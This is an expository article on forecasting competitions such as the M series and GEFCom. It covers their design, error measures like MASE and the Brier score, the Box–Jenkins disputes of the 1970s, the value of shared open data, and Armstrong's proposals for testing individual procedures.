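# Open datasets and forecasting competitions: what they show about forecasting methods, and the problems in their design

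## How a forecasting competition works

In a forecasting competition, participants forecast the same unseen outcomes and an organiser scores every entry by the same rule. Most of the contests that shaped the field concern time series, which record a single quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly population. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) report that forecasters widely treat these contests as the standard test of a method, because entrants must make their forecasts before they see the outcomes, as they would in practice.

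Organisers usually publish the data, including the answers, after a contest ends, and researchers keep testing new methods on it for years. Supporters consider competitions the fastest fair way to compare forecasting methods. Critics, most persistently the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, reply that a ranking does not show why a method won or under what conditions it will win again.

The format grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which compared many methods on 111 series and found that simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* recounts that when the pair presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in London, some of the statisticians there suspected that they lacked the skill to use the sophisticated methods. Makridakis responded by letting other experts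 make the forecasts themselves. Seven people took part in the resulting 1981 competition, all invited by telephone or post, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021). The fifth competition in the same line, in 2020, drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries.

### One contest from start to finish

Organisers of a forecasting competition usually begin by collecting time series. For M4, the fourth of Makridakis's competitions, which ran in 2018, they drew 100,000 series at random on 28 December 2017 from a database of 900,000, most of them from economics, finance, demography and industry (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020, *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*).

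The organizers then split each series in two. They published the earlier part and withheld the rest as test data for scoring the forecasts. The length of the withheld part set the horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches.

| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 years | 138,000 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 quarters | 192,000 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 months | 864,000 |
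| Weekly | 359 | 13 weeks | 4,667 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 days | 59,178 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 hours | 19,872 |

A complete entry therefore contained almost 1.28 million numbers. Nobody can consider that many by hand, so a contest of this size is in practice between automatic methods, where a method is a complete procedure for turning past data into forecasts. Entrants could submit from 1 January to 31 May and competed for €27,000 in prize money, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. They supplied point forecasts (one number for each future period) and could add prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time.

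The organisers also ran standard methods, called benchmarks, and compared every entry with them, because an average error of 12% could be excellent on one set of series and poor on another. Makridakis announced ten benchmarks, all with published code, in Foresight's *M4 Competition*. The main benchmark in M4 was Comb, which averages three simple forecasts.

After the deadline, the organisers scored the entries, announced the ranking and, on 4 July 2018, released the test data. Their public code repository, *M4 methods*, holds the entrants' forecasts and the code for the benchmarks and scoring, so anyone can recompute the ranking, try a different error measure or test a method invented later. Makridakis and colleagues reproduced the vast majority of the M4 methods, but for M5 they could reproduce only the methods of the winners, whom the rules required to share code, and of a few others in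 the top 50.

Many later contests run on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants can submit repeatedly, and Kaggle immediately scores each submission on part of the hidden data to produce a public leaderboard. The final ranking, called the private leaderboard, is based on data that Kaggle withholds until the end.

### The methods that recur

Suppose a shop sold 20, 24, 22, 26 and 28 bicycles in five successive years. The naive forecast repeats the last observation, so it gives 28 for every future year. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last observation from the same season, so the forecast for next January is the value from last January. If each value in a series equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise (a random walk), the naive forecast is the best possible in theory. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data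 Scientists* that any apparent win over it on such a series is due to chance. Share prices and wind speeds are close to random walks.

Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink at a constant rate as the data get older:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,y_{t-2} + \dots$$

Here $y_t$ is the value at time $t$, the hat marks a forecast, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the naive forecast. With $\alpha = 0.5$, and the first year's sales as the starting level, the bicycle forecast is 26, which is below the latest figure because it still gives weight to earlier years, when sales were lower. Holt's version adds an estimate of the slope so that the forecast can continue a trend. It tends to overshoot at long horizons, and damped smoothing corrects this by flattening the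 slope as the forecast reaches further ahead. The M4 benchmark Comb is the plain average of the forecasts from these three variants.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the sophisticated method the statisticians were arguing about in 1979. Forecasters also call it the Box–Jenkins method, after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. The analyst replaces the series with its period-to-period changes until no trend remains, then expresses each value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. Choosing how many terms to include used to take expert judgement, but software now does it automatically.

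A combination is the average of several methods' forecasts. It doesn't require a theory of which method is right, which is why some of the statisticians who first heard the idea disliked it.

Machine-learning methods, such as neural networks and collections of decision trees, learn patterns from examples, so the analyst has to specify much less of the model's form. They need many examples, but a yearly series may contain only 13 observations. Cross-learning addresses this by fitting one model to many series at once, whereas the traditional approach fits a separate model to each. The usual cross-learning model still forecasts each series from that series' own past, but its parameters are estimated from all the series.

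### Measuring the error

The absolute error of a forecast is the size of the miss, $|y_t - \hat{y}_t|$, and the squared error is $(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2$. Averaging over the $h$ periods of the horizon gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}|y_t - \hat{y}_t| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2$$

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count more than several small ones. The best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and their median under absolute error.

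Neither measure allows a fair average across series. A miss of five is serious for a bicycle shop and invisible in a national electricity total, so the series with the largest numbers would decide the contest. One remedy is to express each miss as a percentage of the actual value, which gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

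$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|} \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{2\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

Percentages break down when the actual values are at or near zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, therefore proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the forecast's average error by the average error that a naive forecast would have made on the past data:

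$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\dfrac{1}{n-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

The published history has $n$ observations, and $m$ is the length of the season (12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 1 for yearly). A MASE of 2 means the forecast missed by twice as much, on average, as the naive forecast did within the history.

In the five published years of the bicycle series, sales changed by 4, 2, 4 and 2, so the naive forecast's average error on the past data is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. Suppose the hidden sales for the next three years are 31, 33 and 32. The competing method is a drift forecast, which extends the average yearly change. Sales rose by a net 8 over four steps, so the drift forecast adds 2 a year.

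| | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 31 | 33 | 32 | | |
| Naive forecast | 28 | 28 | 28 | (3 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 |
| Drift forecast | 30 | 32 | 34 | (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33 | 1.33 ÷ 3 = 0.44 |

The naive forecast scores worse than 1, even though the scale is built from its own errors, because the scale uses forecasts one year ahead and the forecasts here extend to three years ahead. Its MAPE is 12.4% and its sMAPE is 13.3%, compared with 4.2% and 4.1% for the drift forecast.

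One series is weak evidence, since a flat spell in sales would have reversed the order. An organiser therefore averages such scores over the whole collection, and Makridakis and colleagues judge that with 100,000 series nobody could win by choosing at random. In M4 the organisers divided each entry's sMAPE and MASE by those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast and averaged the two ratios. The result, the overall weighted average (OWA), is below 1 for an entry that beats that forecast.

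### When the forecasts are made, and what they are about

The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster can use. M4 had a fixed origin, so entrants forecast once, from the end of each published series. In a rolling-origin contest, the date moves forward, the organiser reveals more data, and participants forecast again. A single forecast window may be untypical. For example, electricity demand in one week of May is a poor guide to demand in January. Makridakis and colleagues list the single 28-day window among M5's drawbacks. However, rolling contests require more work from entrants, and more of them drop out. To reduce this problem, participants can submit their code for the organisers to run from many origins.

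Organizers also choose whether the test data lie in the past or the future. In M4, the hidden values already existed when entrants submitted their forecasts. In a live competition, the outcomes have not yet happened when forecasts are submitted, so nobody can look them up. Live competitions are slower and take more work, which may be why only three of the seventeen contests that Makridakis and colleagues surveyed were live.

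M6 was both live and rolling. At twelve points, four weeks apart, participants submitted forecasts and investment decisions for the next four weeks of trading (*The M6 forecasting competition*, 2023). GEFCom 2014, an energy contest, also used a rolling origin, over fifteen rounds, but with hidden past data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts currently runs a live contest for machine-learning forecasts three to four weeks ahead, which Loegel, Talib and colleagues describe in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*. The centre publishes updated scores every week.

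In other contests, participants answer questions about events, such as who will win an election, instead of forecasting a data series. They answer with a probability, which they can often revise until the question closes. Good Judgment Open's *The World Ahead 2026* was a recent example, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, runs similar tournaments for AI systems.

The usual measure here is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

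$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some contests also add the squared gap for the "no" answer, which doubles every score.

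The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$. The score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest when $p = q$, so reporting a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse.

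### The main contests

The "M" stands for Makridakis, and GEFCom for the Global Energy Forecasting Competition. The tourism data come from *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011). The larger total for M5 comes from *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) and includes sums over products, stores and regions. The years for M, M2 and M3 are when the results were published, and the other years are when the contests were held.

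| Year | Contest | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | M | 1,001 series | Economic, industrial and demographic data |
| 1993 | M2 | 29 series | Company and national economic data |
| 2000 | M3 | 3,003 series | Business, economic, financial and demographic data |
| 2010 | Tourism | 1,311 series | Tourism demand |
| 2012 | GEFCom 2012 | About 38,000 hourly readings per load series, 19,000 per wind series | Electricity load and wind power |
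| 2014 | GEFCom 2014 | 15 series | Electricity load and prices, wind and solar power |
| 2017 | GEFCom 2017 | 161 delivery points in the final match | Electricity load |
| 2018 | M4 | 100,000 series | Mixed, mostly economic and business data |
| 2020 | M5 | 30,490 store-product series; 42,840 with totals | Daily sales at ten Walmart stores |
| 2022–23 | M6 | 100 assets | Shares and exchange-traded funds |

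## The case for shared data and open competitions

The argument for forecasting competitions begins with a dispute between two studies. Until the early 1980s, researchers who compared forecasting methods usually ran every method themselves, on series they had chosen. Two such studies, presented to the Royal Statistical Society in the 1970s, reached opposite conclusions about the Box–Jenkins method. Nobody could establish why, because the data from the earlier study were unavailable and either side could blame the other's handling of the methods.

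### The disputes of 1974 and 1979

Paul Newbold and Clive Granger presented the earlier study in 1974. They found that Box–Jenkins did better than exponential smoothing across 106 series, and that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy. Hyndman quotes the discussion that followed, in which one statistician called combined forecasts "non-starters" and Gwilym Jenkins insisted that the human brain, not an automatic procedure, should build a model.

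Maurice Priestley's objection had more substance. He believed that each series follows a true model, which the Box–Jenkins analyst tries to identify. If the analyst succeeds, the resulting forecast is already optimal and averaging it with another can only do harm. Let $f$ be the forecast from the true model, meaning the expected value of the outcome $y$ given the past of the series, and let $g$ be any other forecast made from the same past. Give $g$ a weight $w$ in the average. Nothing in the past helps to predict the true model's error, $y-f$, so the expected squared error of the average is

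$$E\big[(y-(1-w)f-wg)^2\big] = E\big[(y-f)^2\big] + w^2\,E\big[(g-f)^2\big]$$

The last term is positive whenever the two forecasts differ, so any weight on $g$ makes the result worse. The algebra is correct, but it also counts against Priestley, because if averaging improves accuracy across a large set of series, the Box–Jenkins forecasts were probably not optimal. Hyndman calls the belief in a single true model absurd, because real data come from processes more complicated than any model. Priestley could be wrong even if a true model exists, because an analyst with a few dozen observations can only estimate it, and the estimated model can be less accurate than an average.

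In *Accuracy of Forecasting*, Makridakis and Hibon (1979) tried to explain why three major earlier studies of accuracy had disagreed. In their own comparison on 111 series, Box–Jenkins was slightly less accurate than even a seasonally adjusted naive forecast (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020, *The M4 competition*). The result also surprised Makridakis, whose textbook had treated Box–Jenkins as the most accurate technique available a year earlier.

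Priestley again argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify that model. Makridakis and Hibon answered that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments." Chris Chatfield then argued that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins." They suggested that he read some psychology on how biases distort judgement.

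Chatfield's objection was rude, but it had merit. One person had run every method, so a poor result for Box–Jenkins could have come from either the method or the way it was applied, and there was no way to tell which from the numbers. But the same objection can be made to any unwelcome result. In a reply that Armstrong and Lusk (1983) printed in their *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, Makridakis pointed out that critics had accused Chatfield himself of misusing Box–Jenkins in a 1973 case study with David Prothero. The Box–Jenkins analyst in a small 1978 contest on four series faced the same accusation.

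Lack of access to the data was the other obstacle. Makridakis wanted to run Newbold and Granger's series through a standard exponential smoothing program, but he could not obtain the data, even though he offered to let a third party do the work. Michael Geurts, another contributor to Armstrong and Lusk's commentary, suggested that Newbold and Granger might have used an inferior version of smoothing or happened to pick series that suit ARIMA models, but neither explanation could be checked without the data.

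### The reply of 1982

In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) list seven changes from the 1979 study and credit them to suggestions from the Royal Statistical Society discussion and private correspondence. The collection grew from 111 series to 1,001, the forecasts reached further ahead, and the organisers reported more measures of error. Most importantly, experts now ran the methods. Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney produced the Box–Jenkins forecasts, while Emanuel Parzen, Joseph Newton and Rudolf Lewandowski ran their own methods. The participants supplied forecasts and Makridakis compiled the errors.

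Box–Jenkins took an expert more than an hour per series, so Makridakis used a sample of 111 for the slower methods, taking every ninth series starting from the fourth. Most of the other methods ran automatically on all 1,001 series.

According to Makridakis's later account, the 1982 contest had seven entrants whom he knew and invited personally. Supporters nevertheless often describe it as the first open competition. Hyndman writes that anyone could submit forecasts, and Armstrong (2001), in *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?*, praises the M competitions for their open calls. The organisers did share their data and results. Anyone could write to Andersen, Robert Carbone or Makridakis, whichever lived closest, and get a computer tape with the series, every method's forecasts and the evaluation programs.

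Box–Jenkins again failed to beat the simpler methods overall. This time its defenders could not blame Makridakis's technique, but they could blame Andersen's, and Andersen wrote that he had known from the start that he was in a "no-win" situation. Carbone and co-workers therefore tested the effect of skill directly. Carbone reported in Armstrong and Lusk's commentary that neither expertise in Box–Jenkins, nor analysing each series individually, nor adjusting the forecasts by judgement improved accuracy. A later paper, *ARMA models and the Box-Jenkins methodology*, traced the weakness to the differencing that Box and Jenkins recommended for removing a trend. Models of the same family forecast better with other ways of removing and extrapolating the trend.

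Andersen also scored the quarterly and monthly forecasts with the measure Newbold and Granger had used in their 1974 study, a geometric mean of squared errors one period ahead, and got results close to theirs. Box–Jenkins was a little better at short horizons, and at longer ones the choice of method hardly mattered. At least part of the disagreement between the studies therefore came from the choice of error measure.

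### How shared data make comparisons fair

Each part of a competition's design rules out one explanation for a method's success or failure other than the method itself. The organiser gives everyone the same series, so nobody can do well by picking easy ones. The organiser also withholds the outcomes, so entrants can't adjust a method until it fits them. Each method is applied by someone who wants it to win, which answers Chatfield's criticism as far as any design can.

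Common benchmarks then show whether the winning method improves on simple ones. Robert McLaughlin, a business forecaster, recalled in Armstrong and Lusk's commentary that Milton Friedman had applied this test to economic models around 1950, arguing that a model that cannot beat a forecast of no change is worthless as an explanation of change. The choice of benchmark matters. McLaughlin looked at fifteen methods on 68 monthly series from the 1982 contest, and only six beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Most of the apparent skill of the others came from capturing seasonal patterns.

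Finally, the organiser publishes the data and the forecasts, so anyone with a new method can compare it with the original entries years later without the entrants' help.

Shared data lets researchers compare forecasting methods fairly. If ten research groups each test their own method on their own data, none of the 45 possible pairwise comparisons is fair, because a lower error may only mean smoother series. Running the same naive benchmark on every dataset helps a little, because each group can then report its improvement over that benchmark. But a method that beats the benchmark by a fifth on electricity data might not do so on shoe sales.

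Alternatively, each group could run all ten methods on its own data. That takes 100 runs, and in 90 of them a group is running a rival's method, which is what Chatfield complained about. With shared data and hidden answers, each group runs only its own method, and those ten runs are enough for all 45 pairwise comparisons. An eleventh group adds ten more comparisons with a single run. M4 compared 61 methods, including those the organisers ran, which makes 1,830 pairs.

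On their own, researchers rarely make such comparisons. Andersen complained that every new technique was presented with examples in which it substantially outperformed all others, often on the same few famous series, such as yearly counts of sunspots and trapped lynx. According to *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), only 22% of the empirical papers in *Management Science* from 1955 to 1976 tested several competing hypotheses, and fewer than 15% of empirical studies in five leading marketing journals from 1984 to 1999 examined reasonable alternatives.

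The statistician David Donoho described the same arrangement for data analysis in general in "50 Years of Data Science" (2017), using the linguist Mark Liberman's name for it, the "common task framework". The framework has a public set of training data, a group of competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their prediction rules on data hidden from them. Liberman traced the practice to American government funding of speech and language research in the 1980s, when officials wanted a measure of progress that did not depend on researchers' own assessments. Donoho argued that machine learning has succeeded mainly in the fields that adopted this framework, and that statisticians had paid too little attention to it.

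Donoho's evidence is historical. Computing power and the supply of data grew in the same fields over the same decades, so the evidence cannot show how much the common task itself contributed. In his version of the common task, the referee receives the prediction rule and runs it. This is stricter than the early M competitions, in which Makridakis received only the finished forecasts and had to trust the entrants' accounts of how they had made them.

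### What Armstrong admired

Armstrong's criticisms of competitions are about how researchers can learn more from them, and he wanted to keep the core of the design. He wrote in 2001 that the M competitions "provide a model for conducting scientific research," and named five features that management science studies seldom combine.

His first point was the value of empirical testing, which many time series researchers had resisted, preferring to argue from a method's mathematical properties. His second was the value of testing multiple hypotheses. In his view, most academics work as advocates who develop the method they believe is best and then look for support, while a competition puts several advocates' methods through the same test. Forecasting already compared well with neighbouring fields in this respect, since nearly 60% of the empirical papers in its two main journals tested competing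 hypotheses. His third point was sample size. The 111 series used in 1979 counted as a large sample at the time, and the next study used nine times as many.

Independent validation meant that a researcher scored other people's forecasts on one common set of withheld data. Full disclosure meant publishing the data, the forecasts and the details of the methods so that others could repeat and extend the work. Armstrong noted that replications in the management sciences are rare and often fail to support the original finding, whereas replications of the M competitions had supported the competitions' findings.

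Armstrong accepted one exception. In M3, whose results appeared in 2000, companies that entered commercial software did not have to reveal how it worked, and Armstrong thought this was acceptable to get them to take part. The concession mattered because one of the two most accurate entries was a commercial package, ForecastPro, whose method nobody outside the company could work out or modify. The other, the Theta method, had a complicated description that readers struggled to follow. Hyndman recounts that he and Baki Billah later worked out that it amounted to a simple form of exponential smoothing with a trend added, which other forecasters could then use and modify.

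The experts who reviewed the 1982 contest were less satisfied with its disclosure than Armstrong was. Armstrong and Lusk collected seven ratings, two of them their own. Three raters thought the published paper disclosed too little, although they were impressed by how willingly its authors supplied more on request. David Pack of Union Carbide counted about 17,000 numbers in the paper's tables and doubted that most readers could conclude anything from them. Makridakis explained that earlier drafts had more text and fewer tables, but participants had objected to his interpretations and asked for the tables in which their own methods did better. Having advocates run the methods makes the forecasts more credible, but including them as co-authors made the results harder to interpret.

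### What open archives add

Data that came on tape in 1982 can now be loaded with a few lines of code. Hyndman lists packages for R, a free statistical programming language, that contain the data from the M and M3 competitions, the tourism contest and two contests for neural networks. While M4 was still accepting entries, Hyndman (2018) announced that three doctoral students had packaged all 100,000 of its series, which spared other contestants the work of preparing them. The International Institute of Forecasters also links to the M data, which hundreds of researchers have used, according to its *time series* page.

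Published data and forecasts let researchers compare new methods with entries made years earlier. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a contest for neural networks on 111 of the monthly M3 series. Entrants submitted more than 60 algorithms, and none of them beat the original M3 contestants, whose existing forecasts were used for the comparison. Researchers can also combine published forecasts. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in the editorial that opened a special journal issue on *The M4 competition*, report that Petropoulos took the median of the top six entries' forecasts for each value. By average rank across the series, this median did better than any single entry, though on the competition's own error measures it only matched the top six. He chose those six after seeing the results, so the median was not a fair entry, but it gave future entrants an idea to test.

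Most series in the M collections are unrelated, but cross-learning works best when one model can learn from many similar series, such as the sales of related products. To fill this gap, researchers at Monash University in Australia assembled the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), which began with 20 public datasets, many of which group series from similar sources. Researchers can use it to test a method on many kinds of data instead of relying on one contest. One of its datasets, the *Tourism Monthly Dataset* (2020), holds 366 monthly series from the 2010 tourism contest. It has a version number and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so two researchers can confirm that they are using identical data. Otherwise, small differences in the data can be mistaken for differences between methods.

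A dataset loses some of its value as a test once researchers know the outcomes and tune their methods to them. Petropoulos and Makridakis concede that this happened to the M3 series, and Hyndman (2017), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, welcomed the M4 data partly because the M3 data had been "done to death".

### How many M4 entries the organisers could reproduce

Anyone can check the M4 ranking because the forecasts are public. Checking that an entrant's method generates those forecasts is harder, because someone has to obtain the code and run it. The organisers tried to do this for M4, but their accounts of the results differ. In the article that closed the special issue, Makridakis and Petropoulos write that they fully replicated "almost half" of the submitted methods, including the top nine. Their editorial for the same issue says that the organisers replicated the majority. By 2021,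 Makridakis and three co-authors were writing that the vast majority had been replicated.

There were 49 submissions, so "almost half" would be about 24. The three statements might be consistent if the higher figures count only entrants who supplied code, which not all did, or include approximate matches. The lowest figure is the safest because it refers to full replication. It is still a good result by the standards Armstrong described, and the replicated methods include the most important entries. For the remaining methods, readers know how accurate the forecasts were but have only the entrants' descriptions of how they made them.

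Secrecy was one of several obstacles to checking results. One entrant told the organisers that five home computers had run almost constantly for four and a half months to choose the best methods, and few people would repeat that to check a result. The most accurate entry on the weekly series came from the makers of ForecastPro, who used their proprietary software, then reviewed the forecasts and revised those that looked inadequate. Another analyst with the same software might revise different ones.

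### Is a competition a laboratory experiment?

Makridakis and colleagues (2021) call forecasting competitions the equivalent of laboratory experiments in the physical and life sciences. Competitions have one advantage over many experiments, which is that every method can forecast every series. Agricultural researchers cannot grow the same wheat on the same field in the same season with two fertilisers, so they have to assign treatments to plots at random and hope that the plots are similar.

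Choosing the series is harder. The organisers of the 1982 contest filled quotas of different kinds of series rather than drawing them at random from a defined population. Newbold, who had been on the other side of the 1974 dispute, argued in Armstrong and Lusk's commentary that this made formal statistical inference from the results impossible. Robert Fildes, one of the 1982 participants, replied that hardly any agricultural experiment starts with "random fields" either, and that researchers assume the non-random features make little difference. This is common practice, but the assumption needs evidence. M4's random draw does not solve this problem, because the database it drew from was a collection of whatever series people had gathered.

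Experimenters also change one thing at a time. Entries in a competition differ in many ways at once, which is the main reason Armstrong wanted competitions redesigned. Simulation is the closest thing forecasting has to a laboratory, because the researcher creates the series and knows exactly what is in them. Everette Gardner, a US Navy officer who also contributed to the 1983 commentary, had generated 9,000 artificial series with David Dannenbring, varying the noise, the trend and the sudden shifts. They used the series to study a version of exponential smoothing that adjusts its weight $\alpha$ as errors accumulate. It tended to overreact to random fluctuations, which usually cancelled out its advantage when a real shift came. In the 1982 competition the same version lost to ordinary smoothing with a fixed weight. The simulation explains this loss, which showed that the weakness also mattered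 in real data.

A laboratory result should also hold up when the experiment is repeated. Pack criticised the 1982 contest for forecasting from a single date, so Carbone and Andersen moved the date forward through the withheld data and collected 1,528 one-step forecasts from each of two methods. The average percentage error of Box–Jenkins went from 10.3% to 9.8%, and that of Carbone's own method, AEP, from 9.8% to 10.2%. The errors were similar under both designs, but the ranking of the two methods reversed. Carbone concluded that the two designs gave similar results.

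The 1982 paper made a more modest comparison, to the tests that consumer organisations run on cars and hi-fi systems. Such tests suit buyers who need a dependable product for many uses. Makridakis gave the example of a manufacturer that must forecast about a thousand items and has no time to study each one. If the firm's goods cost $2 billion a year and inventory costs are a quarter of that, cutting inventory costs by 10% saves $50 million. He assumed, without giving evidence, that a 10% gain in accuracy would cut inventory costs by at least 10%, but even a much smaller saving would pay for the effort of choosing a better method.

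Newbold was thinking of a forecaster with a single important series and time to study it. He doubted that this person would learn much from averages over hundreds of unrelated series, and wanted journals to publish detailed case studies instead. Makridakis objected that case studies had already failed to settle arguments, since critics of the 1973 study had blamed the analysts. Robert Winkler, who had entered the combined forecasts in 1982, saw a use for case studies, large comparisons and theoretical work. A case study can suggest why a method suits a particular problem, and researchers can then use a large shared dataset to test whether the explanation holds for other series.

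## Armstrong's case for redesigning competitions

In their 1983 commentary on the M competition, Armstrong and Edward Lusk argued that a ranking of whole methods cannot show which differences between them mattered. Armstrong made the same argument in a short 2001 paper on M3. He wanted researchers to test the parts of a method instead, and to find the circumstances in which each part helps.

### Why a winning method explains little

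Armstrong and Lusk thought that forecasters in 1983 already knew enough to stop exploring and start testing specific hypotheses. Every entry in the M competition had several components. Exponential smoothing, for example, needs ways to choose a starting value, estimate the current level, estimate the trend and allow for the seasons. Armstrong and Lusk called the whole combination a "model" and each component a "method". By 2001 Armstrong was calling the combination a "method" and each component a "procedure", which is clearer.

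Suppose a competition compares two methods of forecasting monthly sales. Method A extends the trend in a straight line, applies each month's seasonal factor in full (a December factor of 1.4 puts December 40% above an average month) and uses the first observation as its starting level. Method B gradually flattens the trend over the forecast period, moves every seasonal factor part of the way towards 1, and starts from the average of the first year. B wins, with an average error of 9.0% against 10.0% for A. A firm that already uses A cannot tell from this result whether to change its trend, its seasonal factors or its starting level.

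Now a researcher takes A as a common base, changes one procedure at a time, and forecasts the same series again.

| Version | Trend | Seasonal factors | Starting level | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straight | Full | First observation | 10.0% |
| A with B's trend | Flattened | Full | First observation | 8.4% |
| A with B's seasonal factors | Straight | Shrunk | First observation | 10.9% |
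| A with B's starting level | Straight | Full | First-year average | 9.7% |
| B | Flattened | Shrunk | First-year average | 9.0% |

B won because of its trend, which hid the fact that its seasonal procedure made the forecasts worse. In these invented figures the effects simply add up, so the best method combines B's trend and starting level with A's seasonal factors and has an error of 8.1%, but nobody entered it. Real procedures can interact, so a careful researcher would run all eight combinations of the three choices.

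In the M competition, Rudolf Lewandowski's method, FORSYS, gave the most accurate forecasts at long horizons. Everette Gardner attributed its success to a trend that usually flattened over time. Armstrong and Lusk pointed out that if flattening the trend improves accuracy in general, a firm could make that change to the method it already uses, which is easier than replacing it.

Paul Newbold, who opposed further competitions, also wanted to know why methods failed. He thought that he and Clive Granger had learned more from their 1974 study than their readers had, because they went back to the individual series when a result surprised them. Exponential smoothing sometimes beat ARIMA, even though it is a special case of ARIMA that the analyst could have chosen. Often a few extreme observations had led the analyst to the wrong ARIMA model, which a table of average errors would not have shown.

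### The four proposals of 2001

Armstrong wanted organisers to judge methods by more than accuracy. He had drawn up 16 criteria, including ease of use, the reliability of confidence intervals and the ability to compare the effects of different policies. In a 1982 survey that he ran with Robert Carbone, academics and practitioners put accuracy first, but they also cared about cost, ease of interpretation and ease of use. These other criteria matter more when methods are about equally accurate. Yet the M competition's organisers published no running times, reporting only that Box–Jenkins used the most computer time and that the Bayesian method took five minutes of an expert's time per series. Gardner advised against the competition's combined forecast, partly because its advantage depended on the error measure and partly because a firm would have to run and maintain six methods to get it.

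Armstrong next proposed using domain knowledge, meaning what is known about a series beyond its past values. He accepted that firms often forecast thousands of stock items without it. The M competition supplied brief descriptions of the series, and M2 ran in real time, so its entrants could have used what they knew about the companies and economies involved. Armstrong reports that they did not, perhaps because they had no systematic way to do so.

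The psychologist Lola Lopes had evidence that this kind of information helps people find patterns. In the 1983 commentary, she described experiments in which she and Gregg Oden showed people 500 strings of eight binary symbols. Half of the strings came from a random process and half from a process that tended either to repeat symbols or to alternate them. People who knew which tendency to expect told the two kinds apart better than people who knew only that some strings were not random. Lopes compared the designers of forecasting methods to the second group, because designers have to find patterns in noisy data without knowing what sort to expect.

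The third proposal was to test each procedure separately. Makridakis and Hibon had written that the goal of M3 was to understand the factors that affect accuracy. Armstrong replied that the design of M3 could not achieve this because each entry combined many procedures.

Finally, researchers should state before the test under which conditions their method will do better, and why. They therefore need to describe every series. Armstrong and Lusk had already doubted that the M competition's categories, such as macroeconomic and company data, would prove useful. They suggested describing a series by how much change forecasters expect or how much measurement error it contains. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, list 28 descriptors, including the time interval, the horizon, the number of observations, the direction of the long-term trend and the length of the latest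 run in one direction. Another descriptor is causal forces, the net direction in which outside influences push the series. For instance, rising incomes and falling prices push computer sales upwards.

There are too many possible conditions to test them all. Even if each of the 28 descriptors had only two values, there would be $2^{28}$ combinations, or about 268 million, and M3 had only 3,003 series. Armstrong proposed using theory to choose the conditions worth testing, and using perhaps hundreds of thousands of series with many forecast origins and horizons, which would give millions of forecasts.

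### Competing against a base model

Armstrong also proposed a kind of study that takes far fewer resources than a competition. A researcher starts with a published method that uses the best available procedures, changes one procedure to suit a particular condition (for example, estimating trend differently when uncertainty is high), and runs both versions on the same data. Because only one procedure differs, the test needs fewer series. It also doesn't require anyone to coordinate a group of entrants. If the change improves accuracy, it becomes part of the base method, and the next researcher tests against the improved version.

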